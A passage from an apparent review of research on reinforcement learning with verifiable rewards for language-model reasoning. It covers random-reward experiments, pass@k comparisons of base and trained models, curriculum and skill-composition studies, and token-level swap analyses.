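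Results are much less stable during mid-training. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Averaging the published scores over all 12 gives a gain of about 3.7 points, no more than at the end of pre-training. Large gains became possible, since 15 of the 96 mid-training runs ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 earlier runs, but many other mid-training runs lost accuracy.

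Figures that show only the best of eight runs leave out those losses. They also reintroduce information about which answers are correct, because picking the best run requires marking the test answers. The researchers calculate that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information, but a single bit is enough to choose between a good model and a ruined one. The average over all runs is the fairer measure of what random rewards do.

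The scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the answer. The main scores came from a lenient program that falls back on the last number in a response. When a stricter program required the answer on a separate line, as the prompt had asked, 11 of the 15 high-scoring runs scored zero. These runs often had the right number in the wrong place.

*Mirage or Method?* found a related pattern by comparing models and tasks. It used pass@k to measure how well a model could already do a task. Correct rewards worked across the settings tested, but spurious rewards helped substantially only where the model was already strong. This agrees with the order of the stages in OLMo-2, although comparing different models and tasks rules out fewer other causes.

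### Two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts

A later checkpoint might gain more from random rewards only because it writes better rollouts. To test this, the researchers trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from the start of mid-training, on identical rollouts. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 questions, and each then trained on both sets of responses. The researchers ran 16 repetitions and used the same coin tosses to reward both checkpoints.

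| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Start of mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Start of mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Start of mid-training | Start of mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, but chance accounts for some of this pattern. One exceptional run produced most of the 4.5-point average, and only one of the six planned statistical tests survived correction for multiple testing. That test showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's rollouts, so the evidence for larger changes is stronger than the evidence for larger gains.

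The average gain of 13.7 points is more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points, calculated from the 16 published scores. These runs used no clipping, so the clipping rule cannot explain the gain.

The scoring program again affects the interpretation. Some responses answered the question and then made up another one, so the program could score the wrong number. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, compared with 14.5% for the later one. Under this rule, random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's average score and raised the later one's. The two checkpoints still responded differently to the same training, but it is no longer clear that the one that improved was better at math to begin with.

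### Changing the prompts

Training prompts determine which behaviours the model samples, and therefore which ones a reward can strengthen. Clay and colleagues tested this with random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the mathematics problems raised the model's scores on MATH and the AMC. Training on the WildChat prompts did little to improve its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

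The same approach harmed OLMo 3. When a fine-tuned version trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions fell by only 2 to 3 points. When the same version trained instead on 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instructions, its scores on all three tests collapsed at around the same step.

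Policy entropy rose on the broad prompts and fell slightly on the narrow ones. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on narrow prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do there, while random rewards on broad prompts weaken its behaviour in general. If so, a narrow set should help a model that is already likely to answer correctly. OLMo 3 started at 86% on GSM8K, so its collapse is hard to explain this way unless it was much less accurate on its training prompts.

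The comparison also changes both the subject and the number of prompts, because the narrow sets were smaller and limited to mathematics. Shao and colleagues found random-reward gains with a much larger set of mathematics problems, so for Qwen the subject probably matters more than the number of prompts. Separating the two effects properly would require runs on 10,000 mathematics problems and on 100 mixed prompts.

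*Probe with Participation Trophies* went further and removed the mathematics from the questions. The study trained the final mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on five kinds of prompt, four of which kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. It then tested the model on ordinary word problems, on which the checkpoint had scored 20.5% before training.

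| Training prompt | Runs | Mean final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real word problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and word problem in scrambled order | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
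| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the question with random tokens could still lead to a large gain in the model's mathematics score, but only when the instruction remained. The best run reached 68.5%, but the average for that condition was 17.5%, below the starting score. The instruction made the score much more likely to change. Half of the 32 runs with the instruction moved by more than 10 points up or down, and none of the runs without it did.

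The runs without the instruction did train, and by one measure their weights moved slightly further than those of the runs with it. A plausible explanation is that the instruction makes the model write something like a mathematics solution, even to a meaningless question, so the random updates change how it writes solutions, whereas without the instruction they change how it writes other kinds of text. The prompts without the instruction also left out digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", so the experiment tests the effect of removing all these cues together.

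Gains on newly generated problems were already evidence that recall of particular answers does not fully explain the improvement, and here the training prompts did not have to contain a real question. The model must still have known how to do arithmetic, which it had practiced during mid-training. The mid-training data included material derived from TinyGSM and the GSM8K training problems, but the overall data mixture and the learning-rate schedule also changed.

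Comparing finished models can't show whether Qwen's advantage over Llama comes from its data, its accuracy or the responses it trains on. Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's pre-training text and showed that data can cause such a difference when rewards are correct. The OLMo-2 experiment showed that two models can respond differently to training on the same rollouts. The most direct test of Shao and colleagues' explanation would be to give Llama Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in code and then train it with random rewards, but none of these studies did this.

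## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Correct rewards can make a model reliable at problems it used to solve only occasionally. To test whether training also lets the model solve new problems, researchers compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however large k is. Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), and the base models caught up with the trained ones and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

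### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had released. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained by RLVR. They also tested two pairs of coding models and one pair that answers questions about images. Both models in a pair used the same prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. In mathematics, each model attempted each problem 128 times on most benchmarks and 1,024 times on the AMC and AIME 2024.

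With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models, by nearly 30 points in one comparison on AIME 2024. The base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts grew, and with 128 attempts on MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version. The coding and image models followed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the collection, and on MATH-500.

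| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

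On the new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Much of the narrowing therefore came from continuing to train after most of the gain in pass@1 had been made.

The amount of narrowing also depended slightly on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and the trained models' pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The model trained with Reinforce++ scored higher than the base model on all three sets, but never by more than 0.6 points.

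In these results, training raised the chance of success on problems that the base model could sometimes solve. It did not noticeably widen the set of problems solved within the sampling limit, and it sometimes narrowed that set.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. They base this partly on which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

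They also measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. On two AIME problems, the perplexity of those responses was about as low as that of the base model's own most likely responses. Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a response, so a response could contain a step that the base model would almost never take and still have low perplexity. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, compared with a token the model was certain of.

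### Why coverage might shrink

A trained model's responses usually vary less than its base model's, so extra attempts are less likely to solve a problem that earlier ones missed. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGPO* that the way training reinforces correct answers can make a model stop solving some problems. A frequently used method appears in many rollouts and receives most of the positive updates. Because probabilities must add up to 1, a rare but correct method can become rarer even if it is never penalized. The model may then fail on problems that only the rare method solves.

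Their algorithm penalises wrong responses more heavily than it rewards right ones, and it reduces the reward when most responses in a group are already correct. They report better accuracy and better pass@k on five mathematics tests. If that result holds up, the narrowing comes from how common algorithms weight their updates, and a model can learn from a verifier without it.

Coverage can also grow when a model learns from another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect when a model solves a wider range of problems.

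In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. On MinervaMath, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RLVR model 55.2%. RLVR reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while fine-tuning reduced it on none.

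### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

A base model could match a trained model by guessing. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. This objection applies less to the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing explained the base model's results in mathematics. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the 30 AIME 2024 questions without any working and removed the 12 it occasionally got right. On the remaining 18, the base model still overtook the trained model when both were given enough attempts. The researchers then read the responses with correct answers to the hardest of these problems, those that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. After setting aside one ambiguous problem, they found that the base model had at least one sound solution for five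 of the other six, and the trained model for four. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23.

It can be hard to judge whether a response's reasoning is sound. One AIME problem describes a town of 900 people, all of whom own candy hearts, while 195 own a diamond ring, 367 a set of golf clubs and 562 a garden spade. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and 234 own three, and the task is to find how many own all four. Yue and colleagues present a base model's response, which reaches the right answer of 73, as an example of correct reasoning. But the response adds the four ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. A lenient reader could accept the solution because the formula is right, but a strict one would not. The model may have been lucky,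 or it may have seen the problem before.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that correct answers reached through faulty reasoning distort the comparison between base and trained models. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, and had a smaller reasoning model check each solution several times.

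The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 questions, which came out after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and the AMC, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on MinervaMath.

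Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect this. Suppose that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$, and a share $p_c$ of responses contain sound reasoning. If the group is large, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

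where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $p_c$ is 0.3, sound responses receive about +1.00 on average and flawed ones −0.43. A reward that checks only the answer thus favours sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning is more often right.

The result applies to the average update on the training problems. It doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to other problems or that flawed reasoning disappears. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model soon answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

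The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Yue and colleagues show that a base model can produce a sound solution to most of the hard problems it solves, and Wen and colleagues show that it does so less often than its pass@k implies. But Wen and colleagues' measure relies on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the solutions. If that judge is occasionally too lenient, it will probably accept at least one flawed solution among hundreds with correct answers. If it marks down untidy working, it will penalise base models more than trained ones. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand and also reported results that required every check to agree. These steps reduce the risk from leniency but not from a bias against untidy solutions.

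### Longer training and the count of gains and losses

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that the runs Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short or too narrow. The paper reports prolonged training from a small distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu, Diao and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL's results on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did badly on, as the optimistic side of the debate.

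Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested two ProRL models with 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and as many as 16,384 at some puzzles. They recorded for each problem whether both models solved it at least once, only one did, or neither did, rather than comparing only totals.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost by training | Solved by neither |
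|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. The second ProRL model gained 48 and lost 175, which is far too uneven to be luck. If gains and losses were equally likely, that split would be more than eight standard deviations from even. Phi-4 gained 16 and lost 23, a difference well within what chance would produce.

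Some gains still looked real, and most of ProRL's were outside mathematics. On three of the puzzle tasks, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Mathematics left little room for improvement because ProRL's base model already solved about 91% of those problems at least once.

On other puzzles, ProRL was much more reliable than its base model but had no greater coverage. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

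These counts depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1-in-8,192 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will solve it at least once in 8,192 attempts only 63% of the time. Two batches of responses from the same unchanged model would give different results for nearly half of such problems, so some of the problems in the "gained" and "lost" columns would probably change columns if the researchers sampled again. Wrongly accepted answers add to the noise, because a single one can move a problem from one column to another.

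No number of failures can show that a solution had zero probability. After 8,192 failures and no successes, the chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance is never exactly zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out, because a language model gives every possible token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. A claim that training created a new ability can therefore only mean that it raised the chance of success from negligible to useful, and researchers have to specify the threshold between the two.

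### A curriculum that includes a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew it at 256 attempts and tried to move problems across it. Their method addresses the groups in which every rollout fails, which give GRPO no direction. It runs in three rounds, each with three stages:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs before its first success. They call problems that take more than 32 attempts "Frontier" and those it never solves "Beyond".
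2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 Frontier and Beyond problems, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. Ordinary GRPO trains the model on a chosen range of difficulty.

Training five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the curriculum raised their pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

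The gain in coverage is larger than any that Yue and colleagues found from RLVR, but rewards alone may not have produced it, because the worked solutions come from a teacher and distillation was already known to widen coverage. The result is still interesting because the teaching consists of only 20 to 43 examples per round. The researchers compare only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum. To separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the rewards, they would also need to report results for a model that had the worked solutions but no reinforcement learning afterwards.

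The baselines also look too low. One of the five models is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues considered strong enough to judge AIME solutions. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. A short limit on response length or an unsuitable prompt could cause scores this low. Training that merely helped the model finish its answers would then appear to have widened its range of abilities.

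Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its benchmark scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left about 53 problems unsolved before training, but it reports 86. One table gives Qwen2.5-7B a MATH-500 pass@1 of 63.9% after the curriculum, but another lists 63.9% as the score for two attempts and 46.1% as the score for one.

### Tasks built so that novelty can be checked

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows exactly what the base model has already learned, so several groups have built tasks in which they control what it has learned. These groups don't all define "new" the same way.

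In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a new combination of known skills as a new skill. They first taught a model to predict the output of individual functions that transform strings of text. Suppose one function reverses a string and another doubles every letter. A model that knows both can turn "abc" into "cba" or "aabbcc", but may still fail to apply one after the other to get "ccbbaa".

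Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training problems combined two functions, the model learned to handle pairs it had not seen and then chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

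In a blog version of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the crossing curves appear mainly on tasks where the base model already has a good pass@k. Training can add little on such tasks, so a flat result at large $k$ is weak evidence about what it could do elsewhere. Wu, Xuan and colleagues' mathematics tests support this point because they left little room for improvement. Their other tests support it less well, because the ProRL base model left more than 700 of those problems unsolved and training made few of them solvable.

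In later experiments, models learned to combine skills only if they had some early success. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar test with chains of arithmetic problems over a finite field, in which each answer is used in the next problem. If earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If the fine-tuning had included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part on its own.

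This result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' account, but the difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. They trained on combinations of two functions, which a model might sometimes get right by luck or care. The other experiment used problems with at least three parts. A model that gets each part right 30% of the time completes two parts 9% of the time and five parts only 0.2% of the time, so the model may have produced almost no correct rollouts on the longer problems.

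Experiments on string functions in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On chains of four functions, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A model first trained on composed examples began reinforcement learning at about 40% and reached 50% with half as many training tokens. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses Yuan and colleagues' 24 functions, also reports that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improves accuracy on unseen combinations.

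In real mathematics, the results again depend on what the model practises. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing mathematics problems, joined so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that training on pairs made the models more reliable on longer chains, but not that the base models could never solve them.

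Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, defined a solution's novelty by its structure. They used the number game Countdown and represented each solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes. A pass@k score would not show these differences because it measures only whether the model reached the target.

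### A new puzzle language and a long plateau

Sun and colleagues set a more demanding test, which required a procedure that the base model never carried out successfully within their sampling limit. They invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, so no model could have seen programs in it during pre-training. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

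GRPO made no progress with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise, because every rollout failed. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They then continued training this model with the original reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

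The low initial success rate helps explain the long wait. Each step used 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of 0.1% a step would produce fewer than one correct program on average. Once the model succeeds often enough for most groups to contain a success, each improvement makes the next one more likely. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model of problems that need increasingly long solutions. During the plateau, most of the rewards come from lucky guesses, which carry little information about the method. When the model starts producing correct solutions reliably, its score climbs quickly.

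This is the best evidence in these experiments that RLVR can take a model from practically no success to mastery. The model solved puzzles it had not trained on, so it had learned more than a set of answers. However, it needed a dense reward, which came from test cases that showed which programs were partly correct. The model also began with general programming skills, and Sun and colleagues note that the puzzles resemble the design of simple abstract machines, a standard topic in computer science. Training added a working procedure in an unfamiliar language.

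One study tested how far skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to new problems by having models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects improved on problems that combined the two. They did much worse on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* includes a comparable test in mathematics, where accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

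Training therefore seems to extend a model's abilities most readily from problems that are hard but not out of reach. Cai and colleagues connect their Frontier problems to controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) on this "edge of competence". A problem that the model solves 10% of the time gives GRPO something to learn from in 57% of groups of eight rollouts, compared with 0.8% for a problem it solves 0.1% of the time. Becoming reliable at a problem that the model already solves occasionally is not a new ability by Yue and colleagues' standard. It becomes evidence of one only if the model then solves harder problems, as Yuan and colleagues' model did when it moved from pairs of functions to longer chains.

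### Small models and short runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the cost of computing and put the usual upper limit at 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' own training run lasted 450 steps, about as long as Sun and colleagues' model trained before it started to improve. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the limits seen in these small models do not imply that trained systems in general are similarly limited. The proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because those systems also differ from the small models in size, earlier training and the computing power they can use on a single problem. Measuring its contribution would require giving the same system's base model the same tools and number of attempts.

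## Comparisons of base and trained models token by token

Comparing a base model with its trained version token by token shows where in a response training changed the model's predictions, which counting solved problems cannot show. Researchers give both models the same problem and partial solution, compare their probabilities for the next token, and repeat this at every position. They can then let the base model write, substitute the trained model's token wherever the two models' choices differ, and measure how much of the gain in accuracy this recovers.

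### How often the models disagree

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one using DAPO and the other using SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that keeps the model closer to its starting point. On AIME 2024 responses, the base and trained models gave almost identical probabilities at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

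*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure. It counts the positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ, and checks whether the trained model's choice is among the base model's top five. The table shows the results for four pairs of models on MATH-500.

| Base model and algorithm | Differs, within top five | Differs, outside top five | Base model's entropy where top-five choices differ |
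|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.6 times as high |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.3 times as high |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.4 times as high |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.6 times as high |

The trained model usually picked the token that the base model ranked second. According to the paper's text, no token fell outside the base model's top five, but the paper's table shows that 0.01 to 0.12% did. The highest figure is about one token in 830, so a long response could contain several such tokens.

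The last column compares entropy at these positions with entropy where the models agree. Disagreements cluster at decision points, where the base model spreads probability over several possible next tokens and the choice changes what follows. The training update explains part of this pattern. If the model gave a sampled token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage. For the same advantage, the gradient is 60 times larger at a probability of 0.40 than at 0.99. Any reward, even a random one, therefore produces the largest gradients where the model is uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning on another writer's text also produces large gradients, because that text often contains tokens to which the model gave low probability.

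The pattern also depends on the training recipe. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had made with high confidence, while SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones. At the positions that DAPO changed most, the base model had assigned a probability below 1% to about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens.

### What a swap can show

Akgül and colleagues had the base model write solutions using its most likely token at each step, and replaced that token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's exactly on all four pairs. The accuracies had to match, because every token was either one both models chose or the trained model's replacement, so the procedure reproduced the trained model's own response. Akgül and colleagues nevertheless treat the match as causal evidence.

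The small number of swaps needed is informative, as are the results when the researchers changed the procedure. In one control, they replaced the base model's token at the same positions with a random choice from its top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's, so just changing the tokens at those positions is not enough to improve it. This is an easy control to beat, though, because many of those 20 tokens would make no sense in context.

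In another version, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking whether the models disagreed. This matched the trained model on one pair, came close on another and improved on the base model in the remaining two, while using the trained model for only 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens. The base model's uncertainty is thus a good guide to where a change would help, though the trained model still had to supply the token.

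Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between base and trained models in both directions, limiting the number of swaps. On AIME 2024, the base model scored 8.2% and the SimpleRL model 25.5%. Swapping in an average of 38 SimpleRL tokens per response raised the base model's score above 25%, and swapping in 29 base-model tokens lowered the SimpleRL model's score below 8.3%. The stronger DAPO model scored 44.8%, and matching that score took 280 DAPO tokens per response. Accuracy rose gradually as the limit increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

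The reverse swaps are harder to interpret, because another model's tokens can make a solution fail for reasons unrelated to what the model learned in training. On AIME 2025, the swaps lowered the SimpleRL model's score to below 4%, worse than the base model's score of about 5%, so the mixing itself probably caused some of the loss.

### Recovering the gain on 120 AIME problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used swaps to compare several explanations of the gain in one setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

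Their hybrid uses the trained model's most likely token wherever it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. Because of this sampling, the hybrid's output can differ from the trained model's, so it could have failed to match the trained model's accuracy. It took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and scored 18.44%.

The recovery rate $R$ expresses this as a share of the gain from training:

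$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}} = \frac{18.44 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} = \frac{8.44}{9.32} \approx 0.906$$

The paper reports 90.5%, presumably calculated from unrounded scores, with a 95% interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. A rate above 100% means a hybrid beat the trained model, as on MATH-500 (106.6%). On that test, the rates for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B were 88.6% and 86.5%, so the result is not limited to one model or family.

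The same formula puts the other experiments on a common scale. A negative rate means that the change made the base model worse.

| Change to the base model | pass@1 | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 91% |
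| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | −59% |
| Make the token "Re" more likely | 8.54% | −16% |

### The opening word

All 1,920 of the hybrid's responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no other help, raised its score by 3.2 points, or 35% of the gain. This rise is uncertain because the base model's scores ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated runs. Forcing "Alright, I" instead recovered only 17% of the gain.

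Some of the benefit may come from fixing the format. In 42.8% of the hybrid's responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was often about to continue the conversation markup instead of starting on the problem. Unsuitable prompts had similarly lowered Qwen2.5-Math's starting score.

After the same opening, the hybrid's later swaps added another 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.6. In the second row of the table, the trained model marked the points of disagreement, but the base model used its own most likely token at each one instead of sampling. This added only 1.5 points to the opening. The other 3.7 points, about 40% of the whole gain, came from using the trained model's choices.

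### Why a rule for "Wait" fails

The trained model writes "Wait", a word that can introduce a check, about 5.7 times per response, and the base model 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this difference by using rules to insert "Wait" into the base model's responses. One rule inserted it when the model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Responses that were already going badly may have triggered the second rule more often, but the fall in the overall score suggests that the insertions did harm.

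One successful response shows what the rules lack. The problem is the AIME equation from Clay and colleagues' training experiment. Its solutions lie on two lines that share one pair. The base model failed all 16 attempts, while the hybrid solved it 10 times and the trained model 15 times. In the response that Zhang and colleagues print, the hybrid adds the number of pairs on each line and gets 118, which counts the shared pair twice. The base model would next have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The text that followed, mostly written by the base model, checked for an overlap and corrected the total to 117.

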